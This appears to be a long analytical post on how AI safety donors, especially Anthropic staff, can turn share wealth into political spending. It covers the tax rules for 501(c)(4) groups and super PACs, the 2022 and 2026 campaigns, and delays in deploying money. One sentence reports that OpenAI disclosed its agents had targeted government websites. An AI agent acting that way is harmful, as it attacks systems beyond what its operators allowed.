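| Donor-advised fund, with a three-for-one match | None | $40 million | Nothing | About $2.9 million |
| 501(c)(4) group | None for her; up to $1.74 million for the group | $10 million | $8.26 million | $6.29 million |
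| Sale, then a super PAC | $3.71 million | $6.29 million | $6.29 million | $6.29 million |

The last column compares each gift with selling the shares and keeping the cash. It excludes any state tax she saves by giving to charity, which would make the gifts in the first two rows even cheaper.

A 501(c)(4) group can therefore spend almost a third more on elections from the same shares than a super PAC can, if it has enough other work to balance the spending. It can do better still by selling the shares in one tax year and spending the money in the next, because section 527(f) bases the tax on investment income and election spending within a single year. A group that sells in December 2027 and spends the money on a primary in March 2028 may owe nothing under that section. A group that receives the shares three weeks before a primary has to sell and spend in the same year, so it pays the tax.

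If the donor tells the group to pass the money on to a super PAC, the IRS could treat the shares as a gift to the super PAC and tax her under section 84. Some groups do their election work through a separate fund to avoid the 21% tax, but she would also be taxed under section 84 if she gave shares to that fund, because it is a political organisation too.

None of these gifts is subject to gift tax, which takes up to 40% of what a person gives away beyond a lifetime allowance of $15 million (in 2026). Gifts to charities don't count towards the allowance, and Congress has also exempted gifts to political organisations and, since December 2015, to 501(c)(4) groups. Without the last exemption, her gift to a 501(c)(4) group would have used up two-thirds of her allowance.

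Few employees will fit the example exactly. Many technology workers receive restricted stock units, which are promises of shares, and owe income tax on the full value when the company delivers them. In California's top bracket, that tax takes about half. An employee who sells right away has hardly any gain left to tax, so giving the shares to a 501(c)(4) group would save her almost no tax, and she may as well give cash. Someone who has held low-cost shares for less than a year would pay about 54% of the gain in tax if she sold. She would do better to wait until she has held them for more than a year, if the election is far enough away. People with lower incomes face lower rates. Kaufman calculates that a San Francisco couple earning $200,000 would pay about 28% on a $10,000 gain.

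The tax doesn't have to delay a donation. A donor who sells shares in January 2027 may not have to pay most of the federal tax until April 2028, though California's tax is due sooner. She could give a super PAC the whole $10 million at once and sell other shares later to pay the tax. If Anthropic's share price collapsed in the meantime, she would still owe $3.71 million.

### Is the match worth more than politics?

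The table gives a rough way to judge the employee's regret. With a three-for-one match, each dollar she gives up puts about $14 into charity. If she sells her shares and gives the proceeds to a super PAC, each dollar puts only one dollar into an election. Counting only tax and matching, a political dollar has to do about 14 times as much good as a charitable one to be equally worthwhile.

That figure lies between Neyman's two estimates, which put a gift to Alex Bores at 25 times and 10 times as good as one to an AI safety charity. But both estimates are for hard money, and an employee can pay the capped $7,000 from her salary. If a dollar of super PAC spending does a fifth as much good as a dollar of hard money, as some safety donors believe, the multiples fall to 5 and 2, and a matched gift to charity is much better.

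The best argument for political giving over matched charitable giving is that charitable money is about to become much less scarce. Pledges and matches total $76 billion. If only a twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would be $3.8 billion, and the best safety charities could soon have more than they can use well. If an extra dollar to them did a quarter as much good as it did in 2025, a political dollar would need to do only about 3.5 times as much good as a charitable dollar did in 2025 to compete with the match. Giving to a super PAC would pass that threshold on one of the two estimates. For an employee deciding today whether to pledge more, the number of other employees giving to the same charities probably matters more than tax.

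### Rich at the wrong moment

Most of this wealth rises and falls with the progress of AI. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, $965 billion in May and about $1.5 trillion in November. Shares that an employee sold for $10 million in February would have been worth roughly $30 million at the IPO price. The shares first traded at $111.50 but closed at $81.91 on November 24, just below the IPO price, according to Novaknown.

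In one way, this suits safety donors well. If AI advances faster than the public expects, the value of their shares rises along with the political stakes, so they would be richest when they most wanted to spend.

They might also find it hardest to sell just then. A breakthrough inside the company raises the expected value of its shares, but staff who know about it can't trade until the news is public, and by then the vote may be over. Many of them will also still be under the lock-up in early 2027. Even when the law allows them to sell, employees who expect the price to keep rising have a reason to wait, because each dollar of shares they sell to spend on politics this year might have been worth three dollars next year.

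A serious accident could make Congress suddenly willing to pass a strict AI law while causing the shares of every AI company to fall sharply. Donors would be free to sell once the facts were public, but a stake worth $10 million before the accident might bring in $5 million, or $3.1 million after tax. The law could push the price down further, so donors who planned to fund the campaign for it with Anthropic shares would do well to sell before the campaign started to succeed.

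## How fast safety money moved in 2022 and in 2025–2026

Safety donors have put large sums into congressional elections twice, in Oregon in 2022 and across the country in 2026. Both attempts came before Anthropic listed its shares, so donors could not draw on most of the wealth its staff now hold. The two attempts still show how quickly donors acted when they had cash, and what caused delays.

### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

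In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate who had worked on AI and disaster relief, ran for the Democratic nomination in Oregon's new 6th congressional district. His main outside supporter was Protect Our Future, a super PAC that Sam Bankman-Fried had launched for that year's elections. On February 22, twelve weeks before the May 17 primary, the Portland newspaper Willamette Week (2022) reported that the super PAC had begun spending on the race. Five days later the total was $1,369,519, by Willamette Week's count, including more than $800,000 for digital advertising and less than $13,000 for making the advertisements.

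Over the next ten weeks, the super PAC spent about $120,000 a day. According to Willamette Week, it had spent $5.8 million by April 6 and $10.28 million by May 12, when the newspaper also found that Bankman-Fried had given it $13 million. Axios' *Pelosi PAC blasted for meddling in Oregon primary* (2022) reported in April that the group had pledged $10 million for all its 2022 races, so it spent more on Flynn alone than it had pledged in total.

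In the last days, the super PAC also attacked the leading rival, state representative Andrea Salinas. Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire's Super PAC Goes Negative* (2022) reported that the group spent $813,000 on these attacks and had not opposed anyone in its other races. It spent $11.4 million in total, a record for one PAC supporting one candidate in a House primary, and half of that was spent at least six weeks before the vote.

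Flynn conceded to Salinas on election night, when early returns had her ahead 41% to 19%, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022).

Justice Unites Us, a new super PAC whose stated mission was to support Asian Americans in politics, spent another $846,000 to support Flynn, who is white. The group reported the spending in April, but voters learned only after the primary that the money had come from Protect Our Future, as Willamette Week later reported.

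Neither the law nor a shortage of cash slowed this spending. One man made the decision and had the money, though prosecutors later alleged that he had taken it from his customers. But because the spending started early, Flynn's opponents had twelve weeks to campaign against it. By February 26, four days after the first report, Salinas was quoting the sums in a fundraising email. A rival's campaign manager said that a "tax-dodging billionaire in the Bahamas" had no place in Oregon politics. Flynn's own manager replied that the two men had never met or spoken, which was the right answer under the coordination rules but probably did little to reassure voters.

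Jeff Kaufman's lesson from the defeat was to look for candidates whom local voters have already elected. Safety donors seem to have applied it when they chose Alex Bores.

### Two networks, four months apart

Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They modelled the network on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, already worked for Fairshake.

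Public First launched "months later" to counter Leading the Future, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Newspapers were describing Brad Carson's plans by November 2025. The first transfer listed in Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White, is $50,000 from the 501(c)(4) group Public First Action on December 24, about four months after Leading the Future launched.

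The larger sums followed in February 2026. Public First Action moved $5.5 million to its three super PACs between February 17 and 24. That month it was also running advertisements for two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts, according to Quartz. By February 19 its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, was spending $450,000 to support Bores. Bloomberg Government reported that the other side had already spent $1.1 million against him.

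The table below combines filings gathered by Transformer and Citation Needed's *Networks* with totals and cash balances from two Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

| Date | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Not yet launched | Announces $100 million |
| February 19, 2026 | $450,000 committed for Bores | $1.1 million spent against Bores |
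| April 10, 2026 | $3.56 million spent, including other safety super PACs | $8.15 million spent, including any other industry super PACs |
| Mid-April 2026 | Over $50 million in the 501(c)(4) group; under $3 million in its super PACs | Says it has raised over $140 million; about $51 million in its lead super PAC |
| June 30, 2026 | Says it has raised over $80 million | $31.5 million in its lead super PAC, after sending $20 million to affiliates |
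| July 9, 2026 | $20.8 million spent | $24.7 million spent |

In April the safety side had spent less than half as much as the industry. By early July it had nearly caught up, although it had started later and raised less. Most of the difference came from a single race.

### The last two weeks in Manhattan

Between February and June 9, two weeks before the New York primary, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $3.9 million supporting Bores, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). By June 17, spending on his behalf had reached about $10 million, according to *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, Associated Press, 2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* puts the PAC's final total for him at $15.03 million, and Citation Needed at $13.2 million.

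On either count, at least $9 million of advertising appeared in the last fourteen days. The PAC had been spending about $35,000 a day since February, and its daily spending rose to roughly twenty times that.

Donors had given some of this money only days earlier. Between June 8 and June 11, four Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million to Public First, the network's third super PAC, which buys no advertisements and funds the other two. On June 12, Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Transformer. Public First's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that it took in $3.41 million between April and June and paid out $3.36 million.

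A donor who decided two weeks before the election to give could therefore still pay for advertisements in time and stay unnamed until after the vote.

The late money probably bought less than the same sum would have bought in March, because airtime had become more expensive and voters in the district were already getting a great many advertisements. According to NPR's report on the race, published by WYSU (2026), the two sides' advertising mainly made Bores better known in a crowded field.

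### DREAM NYC

Besides Public First, safety donors who wanted to help Bores could give to DREAM NYC, an independent super PAC. It started 2026 with $50,000 from one machine learning researcher at Anthropic. By the end of March it had raised $402,510, including $290,000 from the same researcher, according to Transformer.

In April an OpenAI employee added $200,000, and on May 5 the Anthropic researcher gave another $500,000. Dream NYC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the group had spent $1.1 million of its $1.2 million by June 3. About $919,000 went to independent expenditures and $181,000, or about 16%, to running costs. One legal bill in May was for $1,360. Seven people had given all but $10 of the money.

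At that point Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.01 million supporting Bores, by Transformer's count, so seven donors with no national organisation had spent almost a third as much on the race as a network with tens of millions of dollars in the bank. You Can Push Back, another super PAC on the safety side, had spent a further $1.9 million.

This small super PAC depended on one person for about two-thirds of its money, and it had to pay for its own consultants and research even though a larger group already had both. But its founder could start it without having to persuade anyone else.

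### Eighty million dollars raised, twenty-six million in the filings

Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, and Anthropic's second gift in July took the total past $100 million. Public First Action's super PACs had reported about $26.4 million of independent expenditures by December 1. Transformer attributes $18.49 million of that to Jobs and Democracy PAC and, in *Defending Our Values PAC*, $7.88 million to the Republican arm. The fundraising total exceeds the reported independent expenditures by more than $70 million, but they measure different things, so both could be correct.

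Anthropic had barred the group from spending $40 million of the larger sum on elections. Some of the rest paid for advertisements that praise politicians without asking for votes, which don't count as independent expenditures. The July campaign aimed at conservatives opened with more than $7 million of advertising featuring Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Public First Action also has its own FEC file for electioneering communications (*Public First Action Inc*), and the super PACs' totals don't include those communications.

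Federal figures also omit state races, where both sides spent money in 2026 (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). A group can also raise money without spending it by election day.

Leading the Future has a similar gap between its announced and reported totals. It said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but by July its three federal super PACs had reported only $75.8 million. Its network also includes a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, and a state committee in Florida. A safety donor who compares one network's announcement with the other's FEC filings will misjudge which side has more money.

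Anyone adding up the three safety super PACs also has to avoid counting money twice. Their receipts through September 30 come to $34.1 million, but $4.35 million of that is money that Public First passed to the other two. The remaining $29.7 million came from these sources:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) group | $24.3 million | 82% |
| Individuals whom Transformer's tracker names | $4.3 million | 14% |
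| Other or unlisted sources | $1.1 million | 4% |

Anthropic's staff gave about $3.4 million of the money from individuals, including $1 million from Dario Amodei on May 4. Voters could eventually look up each of those gifts in public records, but they could trace more than 80% of the total only as far as Public First Action.

### Wins, losses and safe seats

By the middle of 2026, Public First had won every primary it had entered except Bores's, and Leading the Future had won 25 of 28, according to CNBC.

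The industry did worse in November. It spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, adds that most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races also lost. Public First nevertheless called the night a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

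Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on the midterms. Their side lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the next morning, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

These tallies don't measure the money's effect. A network that backs ten candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning will usually finish with about nine winners, even if its advertisements persuade nobody. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found this pattern at Fairshake, which claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Fortune (2026) relays a similar point about the AI groups, which mostly support incumbents.

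Several groups can also each count the same victory as a win. Public First's Republican arm spent $262,625 supporting Senator Ricketts of Nebraska, who won, while Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent. If advertising affected the result, it was surely Fairshake's advertising that did so.

The national swing also distorts the record. Democrats took control of Congress (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so some of the Republicans supported by a bipartisan network were bound to lose. Public First would have had a better record if it had not supported Republicans, but it would have had fewer allies in the party that controlled Congress when it was spending the money.

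The issue of AI may itself have influenced some votes. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But they think it is unclear how much the issue affected the results, because more voters named other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living. If public anger about data centres did decide some races, those results should not be credited to the super PACs.

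A loss is weak evidence as well. On Neyman's April estimate, a percentage point of Bores's chances cost about $350,000 in hard money. If outside spending did a fifth as much good, $15 million would have raised his chances by less than nine points, and he would still have been more likely to lose than to win. (The true effect was probably smaller, because each extra advertisement persuades fewer people.)

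Losing the seat was also less of a setback than it seemed. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the state AI law that Bores wrote. Leading the Future did not attack Lasher for this, so it may have been trying to make an example of Bores more than to keep supporters of the law out of Congress. Fortune's source thinks both sides spend partly to send signals to other politicians. A politician who saw safety donors spend $15 million on an ally might be more willing to support the next bill, even though the ally lost. Nobody has measured this effect, and counting winners would not capture it.

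### What caused each delay

| Delay | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's launch to the first money in a Public First super PAC | 4 months | Organisation |
| Bores's entry into the race to Public First's first spending for him | 4 months | Organisation, and perhaps liquidity |
| Anthropic's share sale in February to the largest staff gifts | 2 to 4 months | Choice |
| The April reports of over $50 million in the 501(c)(4) group to the surge for Bores | 2 months | Choice |
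| The staff gifts of June to their transfer to Jobs and Democracy PAC | 1 to 4 days | Hardly any delay |
| Those gifts to the publication of the donors' names | About 5 weeks | Law |

The law accounts for very little of the four months in the first row, because a new super PAC can be airing ads within weeks. Safety donors had no equivalent of Fairshake to copy. They had to find leaders from both parties, raise money and agree on a plan.

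Part of the wait before February may have been due to a lack of cash, since Anthropic's staff could not sell shares until that month. The DREAM NYC researcher gave $50,000 before the new year and $740,000 after it. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because people also tend to give more as an election approaches. After the sale, staff as a whole had plenty of cash.

The network's two-month delay from mid-April was a choice, because the law did not change between April and June and the money was already available. Public First Action had more than $50 million, of which Anthropic's restricted gift made up at most $20 million. That left at least $30 million for elections, more than twice what the network later spent on Bores in the last two weeks of the race.

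The group may have had good reasons to wait. Voters forget advertisements, and a network that holds its money back can see which races are close and give its opponents less time to respond. But airtime costs more in the last weeks, and the attacks on Bores had been running since the winter. In Oregon, Protect Our Future had spent half its money six weeks before the vote, while Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent only about a quarter of its money for Bores two weeks before his. Both candidates lost, and they differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether spending earlier works better.

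The law may have mattered more after the primaries. By Citation Needed's count, the Public First network had spent $20.8 million by July 9 and only $23.3 million by October 22, so it spent less in those fifteen weeks than in a few days in June. This may be partly because few candidates in November had made AI safety a cause, as Bores had. The industry also held back. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

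But Public First Action may also have been close to a limit. By the end of September it had given its super PACs $24.3 million. Under the cautious 40% reading of the primary-activity test, Anthropic's $40 million could support only about $2.4 million more. To send more than that, Public First Action would have had to spend more of its other donors' money on ordinary advocacy first, or rely on the looser 50% reading.

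## Whether the law or preparation sets the pace

Organisation and choice caused most of the delays of 2026, and the law caused few of them. But everyone knows the dates of primaries long in advance, so a pessimist could say that safety donors would do much worse in a real surprise. The argument runs like this:

1. Some windows close within weeks.
2. Most safety wealth can't become political money that fast, for legal or practical reasons.
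3. The money that can move is too little, or of the wrong kind.
4. Preparation can't close the gap.

If all of this is true, safety donors should stop planning for sudden openings and fund research or slow persuasion instead. The claims that openings can be short and that most of the wealth can't move quickly are largely true, but the rest of the argument is much weaker.

### How short the windows are

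The best evidence for very short windows for influencing policy comes from the spring of 2026. The Trump administration changed its tone on AI safety after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities alarmed the intelligence community, according to NOTUS. The president was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on May 21, but he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On June 2 he signed a weaker version that asked companies to give the government 30 days of early access to new models, down from 90 in the earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Anyone who wanted to keep the 90-day period had a few hours to act before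 he rejected the earlier draft, and another twelve days before he signed the weaker version.

Congress can at least try to move on a similar timescale. In September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess due to start at the end of that week until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

The best reply is that chances to influence policy recur. Members of Congress drafted proposals to override state AI laws three times between November 2025 and September 2026, and a group that is too late to fight one attempt can still fight the next. When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action in February, it warned that "the window to get policy right is closing", but in December Congress was still arguing over the basic rules. Executive orders may not last either. Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI on his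 first day back in office.

This reply is more convincing when a donor wants to pass a good law than when she wants to block a bad one. If she misses a chance to pass a good law, she can usually try again, perhaps a year later. But if Congress overrode state AI laws for three years, being better prepared the following month wouldn't help her much.

### How much money can move

Most AI safety donors' money does move slowly. Charitable money can't be used for election work, foreign nationals can't fund it, and many Anthropic employees have to wait until spring to sell most of their shares. Rich people are also slow to give for reasons unrelated to the law. Giving away a fortune takes thought, and people at AI companies are busy. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

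But the amount of wealth that donors can turn into cash matters more than the proportion. Anthropic's staff and directors could sell about $26 billion of shares from the first day of trading. A tenth of one per cent of that is $26 million, roughly what Public First's super PACs reported spending on the midterms.

The claim that the available money is of the wrong kind looked strong in April 2026, when Transformer wrote that Anthropic's ban on using its gift for elections made it doubtful whether Public First could match its opponents. By November, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026), super PACs that favoured AI safety or opposed the AI industry had spent $44.4 million on federal races, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's side. The larger figure overstates safety donors' spending, because part of it came from groups funded by teachers' unions and Democratic donors, who care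 more about who controls AI than about catastrophic risks. Even so, it is hard to argue that the industry's critics couldn't find enough money for advertisements. Only hard money is still scarce, because the law caps it.

Donors also showed they could give quickly. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers told Axios that the surge reflected anger at the industry's spending against candidates who favour regulation. A fight often prompts donations just as it is ending, and much of the $20 million probably arrived too late to help Alex Bores, the main target of the industry's spending, who lost his primary on June 23.

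### Whether preparation can help

The best reasons to doubt that preparation helps are uncertainty about events and legal limits that planning can't remove. Donors can't know in advance which bill, race or official will matter, so some of their preparation will be for the wrong event. And however well they plan, money in a donor-advised fund can't be spent on campaigns, and Jaan Tallinn can't contribute to them because he isn't American.

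But the longest delay in 2025–2026 was the four months that safety donors took to build a network, and they don't have to build it again. Public First already has its leaders, super PACs and consultants. A fight in 2027 could therefore start with roughly the network that existed at the end of the New York primary, if donors keep funding the organisation between fights. They didn't do that for the Center for AI Policy, one of the few groups that lobbied Congress on AI safety, which closed in 2025 for lack of money.

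How much preparation helps depends on the kind of window. The tables below give rough estimates of the delays for a donor who already has cash.

### A floor vote in two weeks

| Vehicle | Legal ceiling | Likely delay | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 501(c)(4) group with lobbyists | None | A day or two | Lobbyists whom undecided senators' aides already trust |
| A new 501(c)(4) group | None | Two weeks or more | Time |
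| A charity's lobbying | Up to $1 million a year under the 501(h) election, a quarter of it for appeals to the public | A few days | The cap, and the tax on earmarked foundation grants |
| A charity's fair analysis of the bill | None | Days | Research done beforehand |
| Gifts to senators' campaigns | $3,500 per election | A day | Bribery law, if the donor ties the gift to the vote |

The law doesn't limit what a 501(c)(4) group may spend in these two weeks, but the group can't do much with a sudden $5 million unless it already has lobbyists. An aide who has never met a group's staff has little reason to trust what they say about a bill. Advertisements might start in the second week, when some senators may already have promised their votes.

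Sometimes a provision's fate is decided in negotiations between the House and Senate rather than in a floor vote. In October 2025 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included a rule that would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling advanced chips to countries such as China. Negotiators later dropped it, after the chipmaker Nvidia lobbied against it. Nvidia spent $4.95 million on lobbying that year, about seven times as much as in 2024. It is hard to know how much the lobbying mattered. Many Anthropic employees could afford to spend that much on their own, but they would lack people who know the negotiators.

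### A primary in eight weeks

| Vehicle | Legal ceiling | Likely delay | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate's campaign | $3,500 per person for the primary | A day | The number of Americans willing to give publicly |
| An existing super PAC | None | One to two weeks | Choosing the right candidate, and the price of airtime |
| A new super PAC | None | Two to three weeks | Consultants who know the district but haven't just worked for the candidate |
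| A 501(c)(4) group | Under half of its yearly spending, or 40% to be careful | One to two weeks | Enough other work to balance the election spending |
| A new traditional PAC | $3,500 per election | Up to a week | It can't qualify for the $5,000 limit in time |

A rich donor is better placed here than in any other short window. Even if she has to spend three weeks starting a super PAC, she has five weeks left to advertise, while Jobs and Democracy PAC did most of its spending for Bores in two weeks.

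A donor may take longer to decide whether to give than to send the money. She has to judge whether the candidate is any good, whether he can win, and whether she minds her name appearing in the records. Opponents can also attack a candidate for support that comes in large sums from a few people, and early spending gives them more time to do so. Transformer reported that after Public First supported Bores, his opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires.

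### A general election in six months

| Vehicle | Legal ceiling | Likely delay | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate's campaign | $3,500 per person, plus $3,500 more if the primary is still ahead | A day | The number of willing donors |
| A national party committee | $44,300 a year from each person for its general account | A day | The party decides which candidates to help |
| A super PAC | None | One to three weeks | Close races in which a candidate's views on AI matter |
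| A 501(c)(4) group | Under half of its yearly spending, or 40% to be careful | One to two weeks | Enough other work by the end of its tax year |

Six months is long enough for almost every legal step. An employee can adopt a preset trading plan, wait the required 30 days and sell shares over the summer. The main exception would be a badly timed listing. If another AI company went public in mid-May 2028 with a 180-day lock-up, its staff could not sell until around election day.

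Good opportunities to spend money are scarcer than time to spend it. As of October 26, 2026, the industry's network, Leading the Future, had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. The leading Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, two of the candidates Anthropic's staff had supported most. More money might have saved one or two of the losing Republicans it backed, but Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, as Gage notes.

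### An executive decision after an AI incident

| Vehicle | Legal ceiling | Likely delay | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 501(c)(4) group's lobbyists | None | Hours, if officials take their calls | Access |
| A charity's experts | None, so long as they don't lobby on a bill | Hours, if officials know them | Access |
| A 501(c)(4) group's policy advertisements | None | A week or two | The decision may come first |
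| Super PACs and gifts to candidates | None for a super PAC; $3,500 per election for a candidate | Days | The president isn't on the ballot |

The pessimist is closest to right about this window, though not because of the law. Tax law is unusually permissive here because an executive order isn't legislation, so a charity can argue for or against one without that work counting toward its lobbying limit.

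The problem is that one person makes the decision and a few others can reach him in time. If the reports are right, the May 21 draft failed because a former adviser and companies that disliked it could get a hearing within hours, not because somebody outspent its supporters. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the final version as the industry's "latest victory". In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had targeted government websites. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House announced another order and an accord with the industry at the end of that month, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them.

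A donor who wires $10 million on the day of an incident will therefore have little effect on the first decision. She might have influenced it if she had spent $1 million a year since 2024 on a few former officials whom people in this White House already trusted. She can still influence what comes next, since Congress may hold hearings and agencies have to carry out the order.

### Are a few rich donors enough?

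Super PACs can accept gifts of any size, so for election advertising it probably matters little that most safety donors' wealth can't be moved into politics. Each Anthropic founder who sold shares in the listing may have about $176 million left after tax. That is more than twice the $72.3 million that, by Gage's count, all AI-focused super PACs spent on federal races in the midterms, so one willing founder could outspend them all combined.

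A founder may not be willing to give as much as she could. Dario Amodei's publicly known gift to a super PAC was $1 million. A founder has reasons to hold back that an ordinary donor doesn't, because reporters will treat her gift as the company's, and the company has to deal with whoever wins. A movement that relies on one person also relies on that person's judgement and honesty, as safety donors learned in 2022.

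A candidate needs hundreds of people to give hard money, and a few rich donors can't replace them. They also can't buy a lobbyist's reputation in two weeks.

### Freeing other people's cash

A donor can make her own research grants from a DAF and save her cash for politics. She can also use the DAF to take over grants that other people would have made in cash, which frees their cash for politics. Suppose Nora gives a research institute $3 million of her own cash each year. If a donor with a large DAF takes over that grant, the institute loses nothing and Nora can spend her $3 million on politics. But she loses a tax deduction worth about $1 million, so if she wants to be no worse off, she can spend only about $2 million on politics.

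The change takes only a few days if Nora hasn't paid yet. But the DAF donor has to think the institute deserves the money. Nora and the donor also shouldn't make the grant conditional on a campaign gift, because that would raise the legal problems of a swap.

The main difficulty is that there may not be many donors like Nora. Good Ventures already funds much of the field's research, so donors with DAFs can free up only the fairly small amount that individuals give to research in cash. Some of that comes from foreigners such as Tallinn, who could put more money into lobbying if someone took over his research grants, but still none into elections. Substitution is worth doing, but it will probably free up millions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions.

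### Are people scarcer than money?

The two-week vote and the executive order both suggest that trained staff are scarcer than money. Kumar Garg, who runs a group that matches donors with scientific projects, similarly told Pollard, about Anthropic's new wealth, that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The industry's experience is consistent with this, since Leading the Future had plenty of money but many voters disliked its message.

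One person with five or six years of experience in lobbying and advocacy, however, wrote that they wanted to move into AI safety but had seen only one or two suitable jobs in six to twelve months. This is one account, from Britain, but it suggests that some trained people are available and that groups can't afford to hire them. Money and staff therefore aren't really separate limits, because donors can pay for more staff, but adding them takes perhaps a year, which is far too long once an opportunity has arisen.

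Credible messages are harder to buy. Gage reports that two groups campaigned against eleven general-election candidates friendly to the AI industry, all of whom lost, and that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. She warns that most of the eleven were Republicans in a Democratic year. The message was about electricity bills and corporate power, so even if it won votes, safety donors who adopt it may win races without persuading anyone that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Some would also find it awkward to attack AI companies with money they made at one. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores, who lost his race, told The Intercept that the spending in it had helped to "elevate the issue of AI". He may be right, but he also has a reason to want to believe it.

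### A standing group and a super PAC

The most useful preparation, and the most expensive, is a 501(c)(4) group that employs lobbyists all year and keeps enough money in reserve for a few weeks of advertising. A donor who puts $20 million of cash into such a reserve could have given a charity about $30 million at the same after-tax cost, if her income is high enough to use the whole deduction. If no good opportunity comes for three years, the reserve will have produced only about $2.5 million in interest at 4%.

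The 501(c)(4) group's reserve is also a poor place to keep election money, because the group would have to balance that money with even more ordinary spending. Donors would do better to keep lobbying reserves there and election money in a super PAC or their own bank accounts.

Donors could leave less money idle by giving the group a smaller reserve, say $5 million, and promising more if certain events happen, such as a committee scheduling a vote on a federal override. The group could then start work on the first day and collect the rest in the second week. Promises tie up less money than reserves but are less reliable, particularly if the donors would have to sell shares in a company that the same events might damage.

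A registered super PAC costs far less to maintain. One with little activity might need tens of thousands of dollars a year for a treasurer, a lawyer and regular reports. But registration and banking take only a few days, so doing them in advance saves little time. Signing contracts with a media buyer and a polling firm in advance would save more. Any cash in the account appears in public reports, so opponents can see how much the group has. Several safety super PACs already exist, so a new one mainly makes sense for donors who disagree with how those choose candidates.

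### A list of hard-money donors

A list of people who have agreed in advance to consider donating to candidates costs little to compile and could be very effective. If 300 of them each gave $3,500 on the day a promising candidate entered a race, the campaign would start with $1.05 million for the primary.

Most of the burden falls on the donors, who accept a public record that could hurt their chances of a government job. They can consider this before any candidate appears, which is much better than deciding under a midnight deadline. The organiser also has to vet them. One sign-up form for political recommendations asked for a phone number and a professional reference, and a reader who had expected something like a newsletter wanted to know why. A plausible reason is that the recommendations had to stay secret, since an early list of favoured candidates would be useful to opponents.

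### Keeping shares out of charitable pledges

An employee who might want to spend on politics can leave some of her shares unpledged. This costs her nothing if she has already pledged the half that Anthropic will match.

Holding back shares that the company would have matched is expensive. With a three-for-one match, her charities lose more than six dollars for every dollar that later reaches a super PAC. To justify that loss, she would have to be quite sure that politics will offer something unusually good. If she isn't, she should probably pledge the matched half and leave the other half unpledged so she can decide later.

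The unpledged shares can also lose value while she waits. She can limit that risk by selling a small part early and keeping the cash, but she would then pay tax sooner and miss any further rise in the shares she sold.

### Trades between donors

Donors with cash now could also help those who will have it later. Suppose that in January 2027 Congress is about to vote on a bill. Ben, who works at Anthropic, wants the bill defeated but can't sell most of his shares until May. Ruth has $2 million in cash and cares most about biosecurity. She gives the $2 million to a 501(c)(4) group that lobbies against the bill, and in return Ben promises to give $2 million to biosecurity groups of her choice in the summer. The lobbying group gets the money four months earlier than Ben could have given it.

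Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, has described trades like this as an opportunity and suggested they could be formal without being legally enforceable. But he warned that they are "very cursed" between altruists who only partly share each other's goals, and that people have to be careful.

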